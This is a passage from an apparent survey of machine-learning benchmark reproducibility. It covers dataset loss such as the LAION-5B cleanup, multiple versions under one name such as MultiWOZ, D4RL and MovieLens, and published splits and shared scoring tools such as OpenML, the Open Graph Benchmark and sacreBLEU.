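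A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. To remove 2,236 links without anyone having to open the images, LAION compared hashes, short codes computed from a file or web address, with lists from child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). Many of these links were probably dead already.

LAION removed far more than those links. One of the two new versions drops about 65 million items that an automatic filter had rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words. The other drops about 176 million, which removes most pornography as well. Because both versions drop millions of links, anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete whatever is missing, without the comparison revealing which few of those links were illegal.

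For more than eight months, a team that wanted to repeat an experiment on LAION-5B could not get the data from its makers, and since then it has been able to get only a subset. LAION-5B is training data, so the withdrawal did not change any test set, but nobody can now properly retrain an older model on its original list. Losing 1–3% of the items should have little effect on most scores, although it could matter for tasks that involve the kinds of image that LAION filtered out. Link loss may well remove more items than the filtering did.

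### How many datasets are still available

The best count comes from recommender systems, where Mancino and colleagues traced the datasets in 517 papers back to their sources. Their availability table covers 265 datasets.

| | Datasets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public source found | 186 | 70.2% |
| Proprietary | 47 | 17.7% |
| Not shared | 30 | 11.3% |
| Unknown | 2 | 0.8% |

Proprietary datasets belong to companies that never meant to release them. "Not shared" covers datasets that are not company property but that researchers can no longer get. Of the 186 links to public sources, 154 (82.8%) worked, 23 (12.4%) were broken, and nine led to closed contests, unofficial copies, or data available only on request. Therefore, 58% of the 265 datasets were available through a working link to the original source.

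The share of *results* that nobody can check is probably smaller than 42%, because researchers often reuse a few datasets, such as the MovieLens film ratings. By contrast, 46% of the datasets appear in only one paper, and proprietary data is common among these rarely used datasets. When no other team can get a dataset, an experiment on it can be compared only with the methods its authors ran.

### Reasons for not sharing

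Many of these restrictions protect people or companies. Patients have not agreed to have their records published. Film companies own the footage used in *HAPACT* (2026), a benchmark on physical impacts in films, so the public release includes video identifiers, timestamps, labels and scoring code but no video. Companies that log their customers' purchases have commercial and privacy reasons not to share the logs. For Incidents1M, the cost of hosting so many images was also a consideration.

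Deletion can also be legitimate. People who delete a tweet or a video usually want it gone, and a permanent research copy overrides that choice. Several public archives of deleted tweets closed after Twitter asked them to. Researchers disagree about when to keep such copies. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) used a hosted copy of Kinetics that is much more complete than the set of videos still on YouTube. Such a copy is better for comparing results, but it can also preserve videos that their owners have removed.

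### Partial remedies

Makers who can't release the data can often release something else. What another team can do with it varies.

| What the makers release | What another team can do | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A list of items with their split labels | Identify exactly which items were in each part | The items themselves |
| Checksums (short codes that change if a file changes) | Confirm that a file is identical to the original | Files that have changed or gone |
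| Processing scripts | Repeat the steps on the same raw data | Identical output, if its software differs |
| Saved results of processing, such as word positions | Rebuild the processed data exactly | The raw data, which it must obtain itself |
| Precomputed features | Train and test on identical inputs | The original text, images or sound |

Publishing a list of the items used takes little effort and would have solved much of the MIMIC problem. Patient identifiers in that database mean little to anyone without access to it, so a study could publish the identifiers of the patients it selected. For a dataset distributed as links, a list can't restore missing items, but it shows which ones are missing. *D3D* (2018), a paper on a video-recognition model, links to a list of the Kinetics videos that were available at the time and marks every score from the original, fuller dataset with an asterisk.

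Checksums detect when a link still works but leads to a different image. LAION computed its hashes in early 2023 to guard against people replacing images on purpose, and later reused them to find links to illegal content.

Mancino and colleagues note that some recommender datasets replace product images or descriptions with precomputed features, which are lists of numbers that an existing model has extracted from each item. Everyone then starts from the same inputs, even if the images later disappear. But a team with a better way of processing images can't use it, and a benchmark that offers only features from an old model will gradually stop testing what researchers want to know. Features may not solve the privacy problem, because they can still reveal something about the people in the original data.

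When items have already disappeared, the most reliable approach is to rerun every method on those that remain. *Omni-SID* proposes to list the clips that are available now, document the exclusions and test every method on that list. The older ImageBind score appears only as background. This makes the comparison within the paper fair, but fewer clips will be available for the next paper.

Replacing lost items restores a dataset's size but not its original contents. Smaira and colleagues added clips to the 123 rarest actions in Kinetics-700 so that each had at least 700, and released the result as Kinetics-700-2020. The new name makes it clear that scores on the two sets are not interchangeable. *Public Domain 12M* describes a system that replaces each removed image with the most similar one available. That should keep training results stable, but in a test set each replacement changes the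 examples used for scoring.

Dataset makers can avoid much of the loss by choosing different sources. *HAPACT* uses a YouTube channel of film clips that had lost only 0.3% of its videos in eight months of 2020. For AViD, Piergiovanni and Ryoo collected only videos with Creative Commons licences, which allowed them to distribute the files themselves, so every team can download the same 450,000 or so clips.

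Piergiovanni and Ryoo blurred all faces to protect the people in their videos, so they had to drop actions such as smiling and putting on make-up from the dataset, because a model can't recognise them without seeing a face.

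## Several versions under one name

Two teams that each obtain every item of a dataset may still have different data, because many datasets exist in several versions under one name. The creators correct labels and add items. Users filter the data, convert it or derive new problems from it, and often keep the old name in their papers.

### What each change does to old scores

| Change | Effect on older scores |
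|---|---|
| Corrected test labels | Not comparable with new scores. A team that saved its model's answers can rescore them without retraining. |
| Corrected training labels | Measured on the same test, but newer methods learn from cleaner data. |
| Added items | New training items give newer methods a head start. New test items make a new test, unless the release marks the old items so that teams can score them separately. |
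| Filtered subset | Saved answers can be rescored if only test items went. If training items went too, the older method needs a rerun. |
| Converted format | Still valid if the model receives the same input. |
| Derived problem | Not comparable, because the task is different. |

Added items are the usual case for Common Voice, a collection of speech recorded by volunteers that keeps growing from release to release.

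Format conversion can be harmless, but it needs checking. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, gave language models the same manuscripts as plain text, JSON, Markdown or page images and asked them to score each paper as a reviewer would. The format made little difference for three of the four models, but gpt-oss-120b gave higher scores when given JSON.

Data taken from a live website can also change without a new release. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences often revise their scores after the authors reply, and some review sites overwrite the earlier score. At a conference that kept both, Lu found that the overall score had changed in 29.7% of reviews. Lu also had models predict scores from the review text. Qwen3.5-27B came within half a point of the initial score for 78.8% of reviews, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so for 72.8%. When the revised scores were used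 instead, the smaller model did better, with 78.2% against 74.6%. Five of the eight earlier studies that Lu lists do not specify which scores they used.

### Why "tested on yeast" identifies nothing

The yeast dataset in the UCI repository describes 1,484 proteins, sorted into ten classes by where in the cell they are found. Researchers often use it to study imbalanced data, where one class is rare. That research mostly needs two-class problems, so researchers make them from it by setting some classes against others.

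*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on SMOTE, a method that adds artificial examples of the rare class. Of the 73 papers whose data it examined, 39 used the yeast dataset or a problem derived from it. KEEL, a public repository, offers ready-made two-class versions of yeast, of which the review could verify 14. Their imbalance ratio, the number of common examples for each rare one, ranges from 2.5 to 41.4. A program that always answers with the common class would be right 71% of the time on the most balanced version and 98% of the time on the least balanced. An accuracy of 90% would therefore be respectable on the most balanced version but lower than that program's score on the least balanced.

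Two of the problems, "yeast4" and "yeast-0-5-6-7-9_vs_4", have the same 51 rare examples. The common class contains all 1,433 other proteins in "yeast4" but only 477 of them in "yeast-0-5-6-7-9_vs_4". Always predicting the common class gives 96.6% accuracy on the first and 90.3% on the second.

KEEL's file names identify the classification problem, but a paper with its own choice of rare class and only the name "Yeast" does not. Yeast's ten classes allow 28,501 ways to set one group of classes against another if some can be left out.

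Yeast is one of many datasets with this problem. Of the 192 datasets whose size was given in at least two of the reviewed papers, 90 had sizes that differed between papers. Thyroid has 7,200 examples in five papers and 720 in four. Nine papers modified a dataset called "vehicle" and reported seven different combinations of total size and rare-class size. The reviewed papers modified 347 of the 1,756 dataset entries, and for 109 of those, information needed to repeat the change is missing.

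Derived problems can also make the evidence for a method look broader than it is. One paper counted a set of 6,435 satellite image records and its 4,435-record training file as two of its twenty datasets. Intharah and colleagues recommend reporting how many sources the datasets come from. In an exploratory test, they found that a method's margins over SMOTE were somewhat more similar across problems derived from the same source than across unrelated ones, but its wins and losses did not cluster by source.

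### MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ contains over 10,000 written conversations in which one person plays a tourist and another plays a clerk who finds hotels, restaurants and trains. In dialogue state tracking, after each turn, a program has to list what the tourist has asked for so far, such as a cheap hotel in the north. The main metric, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns on which the entire list is right, so one wrong label can make a whole turn count as wrong.

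The original MultiWOZ labels, released as version 2.0 in 2018, contained many errors. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (Eric, Goel and colleagues, 2019) changed labels on about 40% of the turns and corrected 146 utterances. It also merged in labels from another group, because several slightly different copies of the dataset were already in use. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) fixed more labels and allowed several right answers, such as "18:00" and "6pm". *MultiWOZ 2.3* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2020) made two kinds of labels consistent and marked when different expressions refer to the same thing. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) corrected only the validation and test labels.

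Version 2.4 builds on 2.1, so it does not include the changes made in 2.2 and 2.3. Ye and colleagues decided against building on 2.2 because they thought it impossible to list every acceptable answer. They also compiled the joint goal accuracy of two trackers on every version.

| Version | SUMBT | TRADE |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 48.8% | 48.6% |
| 2.1 | 49.0% | 45.6% |
| 2.2 | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| 2.3 | 52.9% | 49.2% |
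| 2.4 | 61.9% | 55.1% |

The two trackers are practically tied on 2.0 but nearly seven points apart on 2.4. A new method that scored 54% on 2.4 would seem to beat SUMBT's 49.0% on 2.1 by five points, but SUMBT scores about 62% on 2.4, eight points higher than the new method.

The five trackers that Eric and colleagues tested all scored two to four points lower on MultiWOZ 2.1 than on 2.0, but their ranking stayed the same. The ranking did change between 2.1 and 2.4, where six of the 28 pairs among the eight trackers that Ye and colleagues compared swap places. For example, TripPy scores higher than SOM-DST on 2.1 (55.2% to 51.2%) but lower on 2.4 (64.8% to 66.8%).

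Part of the reason may be that some teams had already made their own corrections. TRADE's code repairs some common label errors, SimpleTOD's code cleans part of the test labels, and TripPy's code accepts variant spellings. Scores published under "MultiWOZ 2.1" could therefore have been computed with different labels even before 2.4 was released.

MultiWOZ is also used to test the replies a system writes, and papers scored these differently too. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) found inconsistencies in how papers preprocessed the data and computed three standard metrics: BLEU, the rate at which the system offers a suitable place, and the rate at which it also answers every request. They re-evaluated 13 systems under conditions as equal as they could make them, and concluded that the published scores were not directly comparable, a problem that version numbers alone would not have solved. They released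 a separate scoring script for later papers.

### MovieLens and Amazon Reviews

Said and Bellogín noted that papers on recommender systems often say only that they used "MovieLens" or "Amazon". MovieLens has releases of about 100,000, 1 million, 10 million, 20 million, 25 million and 32 million ratings. The two smallest use whole stars, and the larger ones also allow half stars. The Amazon collection has releases from 2014, 2018 and 2023, with about 143 million, 233 million and 572 million reviews. Each release is divided into product categories, so even "Amazon Books" can mean any of three datasets.

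Most teams then filter the data before they split it. A common rule keeps only people and items with at least *k* interactions, such as ratings or purchases, because a model can learn little about a person from one rating. Suppose four people rated these films, in this order:

- Eva: A, B, C
- Finn: A, B
- Gus: C, D
- Hana: D

With *k* = 2, Hana has too few ratings. Once she is removed, film D has only one rating left. Removing D leaves Gus with one film, and removing Gus leaves C with one rating. Only Eva and Finn remain, each with films A and B. A team may apply the filter once or repeat it until nothing more drops out, which gives a "2-core".

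| What the team does | People left | Films left | Ratings left | Eva's last film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4 | 4 | 8 | C |
| Filters films, then people, once | 3 | 4 | 7 | C |
| Filters people, then films, once | 3 | 3 | 6 | C |
| Repeats until nothing changes | 2 | 2 | 4 | B |

All three filtering teams could write that they kept people and films with at least two ratings. But if they hold out each person's last film for testing, the team that repeats the filter tests Eva on B, which the others use for training. Repeating the filter also makes the test easier. Without a filter, a model trained on Eva's ratings of A and B must choose between C and D. After the repeated filter, B is the only film left to recommend to her, so the model cannot be wrong.

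Real datasets shrink less, but still a lot. The 2014 Amazon release includes a 5-core version with about 41 million of the 143 million reviews. People and products with few reviews are usually the hardest to make predictions for, so removing them probably raises most scores. It can also change which method scores best, since some methods are designed for people with little history.

The same filter can have little effect on other datasets. MovieLens already leaves out people with fewer than 20 ratings, so a five-rating minimum at first removes only rarely rated films. But many teams turn ratings into "likes" before filtering, by keeping only those of four stars or more. Some people then have fewer than five ratings left, so the order of the two steps also matters.

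To identify its data, a paper therefore has to give the release, the category, any rating cut-off, the value of *k*, the order of the steps and whether it repeated the filter. If the licence allows, it can instead publish a list of the ratings left after filtering.

### D4RL

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed record of earlier actions, and *D4RL* (2020) introduced the datasets that became the field's standard benchmark. Many of them record simulated robots learning to run or hop, and these exist in versions v0, v1 and v2.

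Researchers mixed these versions when they copied baseline scores from earlier papers. The 2021 paper on Decision Transformer, which chooses actions much as a language model chooses the next word, compared its own results on v2 with published v0 scores for an older method, CQL. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) pointed out the mismatch and warned that the results might not be comparable. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) found the same mix, attributed it to the effort of rerunning other groups' methods, and added that many papers did not clearly state which version they used.

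The copied CQL scores were also low for v0. *Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares them with v0 scores from d3rlpy, a software library with its own implementation of CQL. On data from a moderately good hopping robot, the original score was 58.0 and d3rlpy's was 100.7. Since the data version was the same, the gap must come from the code, the settings or the scoring. The d3rlpy scores are the best that each run reached during training, which raises them. Matching the data version in the Decision Transformer comparison would have removed one difference but left this gap between CQL scores.

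Some later papers handled the versions more carefully. *d3rlpy* (2021), the library's paper, reran a method called IQL on v0 because the IQL paper had not reported v0 scores. *VIPO* (2025) explains where each baseline score came from. It copied scores only from papers that had used v2, and for the other methods it used existing v2 reruns or did its own. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026) includes the version in every dataset name and says which methods it reran. But *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that papers still sometimes copy results across v0 and v2.

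*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) regenerated D4RL's tasks because the originals depend on simulation software that nobody maintains. The new data is not identical, since the simulators have changed, but some names are almost the same and could be confused. For example, in a task where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, "antmaze-umaze-v2" is an original dataset and "antmaze/umaze-v2" is its regenerated counterpart.

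| Maze | BC, original | IQL, original | BC, regenerated | IQL, regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 55 | 77 | 97.7 | 87.7 |
| medium-diverse | 1 | 74 | 16.3 | 21.3 |
| large-play | 0 | 42 | 20.0 | 29.0 |

BC imitates the recorded actions, while IQL tries to learn which of them worked best. IQL's lead over BC shrinks on the regenerated data, and on the smallest maze IQL scores lower than BC. The scores for the original data are those listed in *ReBRAC-v2*. Younis and colleagues report the score of each run's best checkpoint, so differences in scoring may explain some of the change.

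Even the scale can differ between versions. D4RL scores are normalised so that a random program gets 0 and an expert gets 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{expert}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where *R* is the total reward. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, D4RL's random program gets about −280 and its expert 12,135. Minari also has a separate set of newly made robot datasets, and its HalfCheetah expert gets about 1.34 times as much reward, or roughly 16,260. If the random score stays about the same, a program that earns 12,135 scores 100 on D4RL's scale and about 75 on Minari's.

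### Correction or continuity

Correcting a benchmark's errors improves the measurement but makes new scores incomparable with old ones. For MultiWOZ, the case for correction is strong. The best trackers reached only about 60% on version 2.1. Ye and colleagues changed at least one label on 39.7% of the test turns, so a tracker that agreed with all their corrections would match the old labels on only about 60% of turns under strict scoring. Much of any further progress on 2.1 could therefore have come from reproducing the annotators' errors.

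That estimate probably overstates the damage, because some changes only standardised spellings. Five computer science students compared the two sets of labels on 50 conversations. They judged the new label better on about 20% of turns and the old one better on about 1%.

A new version is harder to justify when the corrections are smaller. Moving from MultiWOZ 2.1 to 2.2 changed SUMBT's score by 0.7 points and TRADE's by 1.0, but created another set of scores that papers could mix up. Version 2.2 had other benefits, such as standard annotations of where answers appear in the text, which earlier teams had each worked out in their own way. A benchmark maker who only wants to fix a few labels could collect corrections and release them together, so that researchers rerun their baselines less often. Corrections to language-model benchmarks involve the same trade-off.

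A single conversion factor cannot make scores from versions 2.1 and 2.4 comparable. The eight trackers scored an average of 10.8 points higher on 2.4, but individual gains ranged from 5.4 to 17.3, so adding 10.8 to an old score could misjudge a method by more than six points.

Several practices preserve most of the old record while allowing corrections:

- **Frozen versions.** The makers of MovieLens keep the numbered releases unchanged and warn researchers not to report results on the "latest" files, which change over time. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, list each variant of a dataset as a separate entry in their collection for research on algorithmic fairness. Their package downloads the data from its original source, so a file that changes there could still change under the same entry.
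- **Instructions for rebuilding.** Minari puts a version number in each dataset's name, and stores the random seeds, the software versions and a link to the generating script. A later team can then regenerate the data or find out why its own copy differs.
- **Rerun baselines.** A new release is much more useful if its makers publish scores for older methods on it, as Ye and colleagues did for eight trackers. Without these, the first teams to use the release have nothing to compare with and may be tempted to copy old scores.
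- **Change logs.** A list of the kinds of errors fixed helps readers judge a correction, but a list of the changed items is more useful. For the roughly 60% of MultiWOZ test turns whose labels did not change, an answer gets the same mark under 2.1 and 2.4. A team that has an older tracker's answers could compare methods on those turns alone.

A new version may change only part of a dataset. Ye and colleagues kept the training labels from MultiWOZ 2.1 in version 2.4, partly to encourage methods that cope with errors. A tracker trained on 2.1 can therefore be tested on 2.4 without retraining, although its settings were chosen with the old validation labels.

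## Fixed official splits and shared evaluation code

To get comparable results, two teams with the same release of a dataset still need the same split and the same way of computing the score. The makers of the dataset can remove much of the variation between papers by publishing an exact split and the scoring code. A whole field then chooses its methods by their scores on one set of test items, and researchers disagree about how much harm that does.

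### How to publish a split

Another team can rebuild a split if it can start from the published release and give every item the same split label. To make this possible, the benchmark's makers should publish six things.

| What to publish | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Release number | Version 2.0 | Teams apply one list to two different datasets |
| Stable item identifiers | A code that stays with a photograph for good | "Row 57" becomes another item once somebody sorts the file |
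| Full list for each part | Three files of identifiers | Teams rebuild the split from a description and get different results |
| Exclusion rule | "Without exact duplicates" | Nobody can tell an excluded item from a lost one |
| Grouping key | The patient, for X-rays | A team that adds new images puts one patient in both training and test |
| Checksum of each list | A short code computed from the file | Nobody notices that a copy has changed |

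A team can repeat the split from the release and the lists alone. It also needs the grouping key and the exclusion rule to extend the dataset, draw a new split, or judge whether the old one leaks.

*EquivSVA* (Aditi, 2026) published most of these for a dataset that tests whether language models can write correctness checks for hardware designs. The dataset has 120 "behaviour families", each with four differently written circuits that do the same thing. Aditi split the dataset by family, so all four circuits stay together. The split has 72 families for training, 24 for validation and 24 for testing, with the same mix of circuit types in each part. Aditi put families that earlier experiments might have exposed into training. The release, tagged v2.0, includes the split file and a list of the dataset's contents.

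### Why a random seed is not enough

Many papers publish only the seed of a random split. The seed fixes the random numbers, but those numbers usually pick positions in a file, not specific items, so two teams can truthfully report the same seed and still have different test items. Suppose a file lists ten items, A to J, and the seed picks positions 3 and 8 for testing, which are C and H. If another team's copy lacks item B, the same positions hold D and I. In practice, the shorter file would probably change the positions too.

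Sorting the file first removes part of the problem. *BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) describes a tool that picks test items for scientific datasets. For tables, the tool hashes the contents of each row and sorts the rows by hash, so their original order no longer matters. But if the dataset's makers correct one value, that row gets a new hash and moves.

Hashing a stable identifier avoids this. A team can turn each identifier's hash into a number from 0 to 99 and put the item in the test set if the number is below 10. Each item's assignment depends only on its own identifier, so deleting B leaves every other item where it was, and new items can join later without moving old ones. But the size of the test set is only approximate. With 1,000 items in total, the test set would usually have between 81 and 119.

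A published list is still safer than any rule, because nobody has to run code to use it. A list of 50,000 short identifiers takes up about half a megabyte.

### OpenML tasks

OpenML, a public dataset repository, publishes its splits as part of what it calls a task. *OpenML* (2014), a paper describing the platform, gives the example of a task on version 1 of the "anneal" dataset. The task specifies the column to predict and ten-fold cross-validation, and it includes a file that assigns the rows to folds. A team downloads the task, runs its method, and uploads a prediction for every test row. The server computes the metrics, so all the scores on one task come from the same code. Since teams upload their predictions, a later team could also compare two methods row by row with McNemar's test.

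*OpenML Benchmarking Suites* (2017) proposed grouping tasks into standard collections, so that teams also test on the same datasets. One widely used collection is OpenML-CC18, whose selection rules are on OpenML's *Benchmarking* page. It leaves out datasets whose rows belong to groups or form a time series, because random cross-validation would be wrong for them. It also leaves out subsets of larger datasets and two-class problems derived from datasets with more classes, such as the many versions of "yeast". OpenML recommends it over the older OpenML100, which included time series and some datasets that were too easy.

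OpenML leaves several choices to the author:

- **Computing time.** *AMLB* (2022), a benchmark for programs that choose and tune models automatically, uses 71 classification and 33 regression tasks from OpenML. Its makers had to set time and hardware limits separately, because the tasks contain none. A program that searches for a day would normally beat the same program stopped after ten minutes.
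- **Preprocessing.** One team may fill in missing values with averages and another may drop the column. Here, preprocessing counts as part of the method.
- **Honest tuning.** Every row's label is public, so a team can choose its settings by their scores on the test folds. The server cannot detect this.

### The Open Graph Benchmark

Research on learning from graphs (networks such as molecules or citation links) had the same problems with splits as research on recommender systems. Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020) describe an example from chemistry in *Open Graph Benchmark*. Several groups split molecules by scaffold, the rings and links that remain after removing side chains, so that test molecules would differ in structure from training molecules. But the groups implemented the rule so differently that their results were not directly comparable.

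The Open Graph Benchmark offers 15 datasets, each with a fixed split. One line of code downloads a dataset, and another returns the lists of training, validation and test items. A shared evaluator scores a model's predictions with the metric chosen for that dataset. For molecules, Hu and colleagues standardised the hardest version of the scaffold split, in which the test molecules are as varied as possible.

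Most of the official splits imitate a realistic use. Hu and colleagues also tested some models on random splits to measure how the split affects scores. The table gives each score in the dataset's own metric, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| What the model predicts | Official test set | Official split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of an Amazon product | Less popular products than in training | 78.5 | 88.2 |
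| Functions of a protein | Other species | 77.7 | 87.8 |
| Subject area of a scientific paper | Later papers | 71.7 | 73.5 |
| Which drugs interact | Drugs that act on other proteins | 53.9 | 80.9 |
| Whether a molecule blocks HIV | Molecules with other scaffolds | 77.1 | 82.7 |
| Name of a function in a program | Other software projects | 16.0 | 21.6 |

The random split gave a higher score in every row, by 2 to 27 points. One of the 15 datasets, on biomedical relationships, has a random official split because Hu and colleagues could not find out when researchers had made each discovery.

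The test labels are public, so the benchmark also depends on rules. According to the Open Graph Benchmark's *Rules for the Experimental Protocol*, teams may use training labels in any way, validation labels only for choosing settings, and test labels only for the final score. The one exception is ogbl-collab, where a model predicts which researchers will work together in 2019. Once teams have fixed their settings, they may also give the model the 2018 collaborations that serve as validation data.

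That exception affects both scores and rankings. Without the 2018 data, Node2Vec scored 48.9 and GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, scored 48.1. With it, GraphSAGE scored 54.6. Two papers can both follow the dataset's rules and report scores for the same method that differ by more than six points because only one used the extra data.

The Open Graph Benchmark's leaderboard rules call for teams to run their method with ten random seeds, report the average and spread, and declare any outside data. The rules don't limit tuning time or prevent a team with a large pretrained model from competing against one that has only the benchmark's own data.

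Fixing a split also preserves its mistakes, and the makers of the Open Graph Benchmark have had to replace three datasets. In ogbg-code, the input contained part of the answer. In ogbl-citation and ogbl-wikikg, a bug affected the false answers that a model has to rank below the true one. The makers gave the corrected datasets new names, such as ogbl-citation2, and the benchmark's site keeps the old citation leaderboard with the reason for closing it and the software versions it covers. The makers' own baseline, a graph neural network called GCN, scored 0.846 on the old citation dataset and 0.847 on the new one, so the bug had barely affected that method, but nobody could have known this without rerunning it.

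In August 2020, the Open Graph Benchmark changed the metric for ogbg-molpcba, a large set of molecules, without changing the dataset's name. A note on the leaderboard mentions the change, but someone who copies an old score from a paper will not see it.

### sacreBLEU

Machine translation had well-known official test sets from WMT, an annual conference, but papers still reported scores that were not comparable. The usual metric is BLEU, as for COCO captions, with a human translation as the reference. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, points out that BLEU depends on how the program cuts the text into words. If one team treats "rich-text" as one word and another treats it as two, they count different word sequences.

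Post scored the output of one translation system several times, changing only how the text was processed. The same German-to-English translations scored 31.2, 31.7 or 33.0 depending on how the text was split up, and ignoring capitalization raised the highest score to 34.2. Across 12 language pairs, the gap between the lowest and highest case-sensitive scores averaged about one point, which is more than many papers report as an improvement. Post also checked seven influential papers and could not determine the exact scoring method in four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer.

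WMT's 2014 English–German test set exists in two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004. The organisers had removed about 10% of the sentences because of errors and later restored them in corrected form. Many researchers didn't know this and did not say which version they had used.

Post's program, sacreBLEU, fixes both problems. It downloads the test set and the human reference translations itself, so users never handle the references. They submit ordinary text, and the program separates it into words as WMT does. It also prints a short code with the score, listing the test set, the language pair, how capitals are treated, how words are separated and the program version. The two versions of the 2014 test set have different names in the code. Post took the idea from research on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences), where everyone had used the same scoring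 program and settings file for almost thirty years.

sacreBLEU does not control the training data, the tuning, or how many systems a team tried before reporting its best. It also works only if people use it and publish the version string it prints with each score. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) examined 769 papers and found that authors often left this string out, and that some compared sacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools. In 2020, two years after sacreBLEU was released, papers that did not use it still copied BLEU scores and compared incompatible ones, although the tool was free and took one command to install.

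### Common Voice

An official split doesn't have to cover the whole dataset. In Mozilla's Common Voice, volunteers check each other's recordings, and the official splits use only some of the approved clips. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) analysed the Pashto part of version 24.0, released in December 2025. Of the 687,158 approved Pashto clips, 19.91% are in the official training, validation and test parts, which leaves out about 550,000.

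Jahani and colleagues read this as a deliberate choice that keeps the test stable and lets researchers build their own training sets from the rest. This seems sensible for a language with little data, where ignoring four-fifths of the approved speech would be wasteful. But two papers can then report scores on the same official test set after training on very different amounts of speech. A similar problem arose with the extra images in the Karpathy split of COCO.

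Volunteers read from a shared list of sentences, and each sentence has about a dozen approved recordings on average. A small group of speakers contributed most of the clips. A team that trains on every approved clip outside the test set may therefore train on sentences or voices that occur in it. To prevent this, the team has to remove all clips that share a speaker or a sentence with the test set. It also has to publish a list of the remaining clips.

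The release number matters more here than for most datasets. The Pashto part grew from 1.5 hours of recordings in June 2023 to 115 hours in December 2024 and 2,769 hours a year later.

### Six taggers on one split and on twenty

Shared splits let researchers compare methods on identical items, but the results may still depend on which items they use. *We need to talk about standard splits* (Gorman and Bedrick, 2019) tested this on part-of-speech tagging, where a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers had inherited their split of Wall Street Journal articles from a 2002 paper by Michael Collins, with sections 0 to 18 for training, 19 to 21 for validation and 22 to 24 for testing.

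Gorman and Bedrick chose nine taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each of which had claimed the best result of its time. Three did not compile or run, so the researchers retrained the other six on the Collins split. The scores were close to the published ones, and the taggers ranked in the same order. They did this on two versions of the articles, one with the original Penn Treebank labels and a somewhat smaller one, OntoNotes, which one experienced annotator had relabelled.

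They then drew 20 random 80/10/10 splits of each version and retrained all six taggers on each split. For every split, they used McNemar's test to check whether the better tagger's lead was significant. Because running 20 tests makes a false positive more likely, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.25%.

The table compares each tagger with the next better one. The leads are in percentage points of accuracy on the Collins split.

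| Comparison | Lead, Penn Treebank | Significant on random splits | Lead, OntoNotes | Significant on random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins over TnT | 0.68 | 20 of 20 | 0.57 | 20 of 20 |
| LAPOS over Collins | 0.08 | 20 of 20 | 0.30 | 7 of 20 |
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 | 1 of 20 | 0.05 | 0 of 20 |
| NLP4J over Stanford | 0.07 | 19 of 20 | 0.28 | 20 of 20 |
| Flair over NLP4J | 0.32 | 20 of 20 | 0.48 | 20 of 20 |

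On the Collins split of the Penn Treebank, all five leads were significant. Four of them held up on random splits, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS did not. On OntoNotes, that lead was not significant even on the Collins split. The stricter significance threshold explains part of this result, but it cannot change which tagger scores higher, and Stanford scored below LAPOS on two random splits of the Penn Treebank and 14 of OntoNotes.

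The size of a lead on the Collins split did not show whether the lead was reliable. Stanford's unreliable lead of 0.13 percentage points, about 170 of the 129,654 test words, was larger than two other leads on the Penn Treebank that held up almost every time.

Gorman and Bedrick suggest that the Stanford tagger's lead was "overfit to the standard split". They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the lead was accidental. McNemar's test treats each word as separate evidence, but errors cluster because an article repeats its words. The test also ignores the variation that comes from training on different articles. Either problem could make an accidental lead look significant, even if nobody had tuned anything to the test set.

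The experiment also shows that copying scores from papers can distort a comparison, even on a fixed split. In the published papers, NLP4J leads Stanford by 0.32 points, but when Gorman and Bedrick ran both, the lead was 0.07 points.

They recommend adding random splits with corrected significance tests to the usual evaluation. One difficulty they note is that retraining Flair 20 times took more computing power than many groups have. Another is that scores were slightly higher on random splits, probably because they had shuffled individual sentences, so parts of one article ended up in both training and test. In the Collins split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set, and a random split spreads such words more evenly.

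### Are random splits too easy?

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits do not solve the problem, because they make models look better than they will be on new text. They trained models for seven language tasks and compared the models' scores on several kinds of split with their scores on a new sample from similar sources. The new sample was news from the Chinese agency Xinhua for tagging, and the last year of the collection for classifying headlines.

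They also built adversarial splits, in which the test items resemble each other and differ as much as possible from the training items. The table shows four of the tasks. Each score is the share of a guessing program's errors that the model avoids, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Standard split | Random splits | Adversarial splits | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
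| Spotting swapped words | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Telling which word a sentence contains | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Classifying news headlines | none | 0.681 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks. Adversarial splits were closer on average but still overestimated it on four. The ranking of models could also change. Removing the tagger's layer that makes neighbouring labels consistent lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample.

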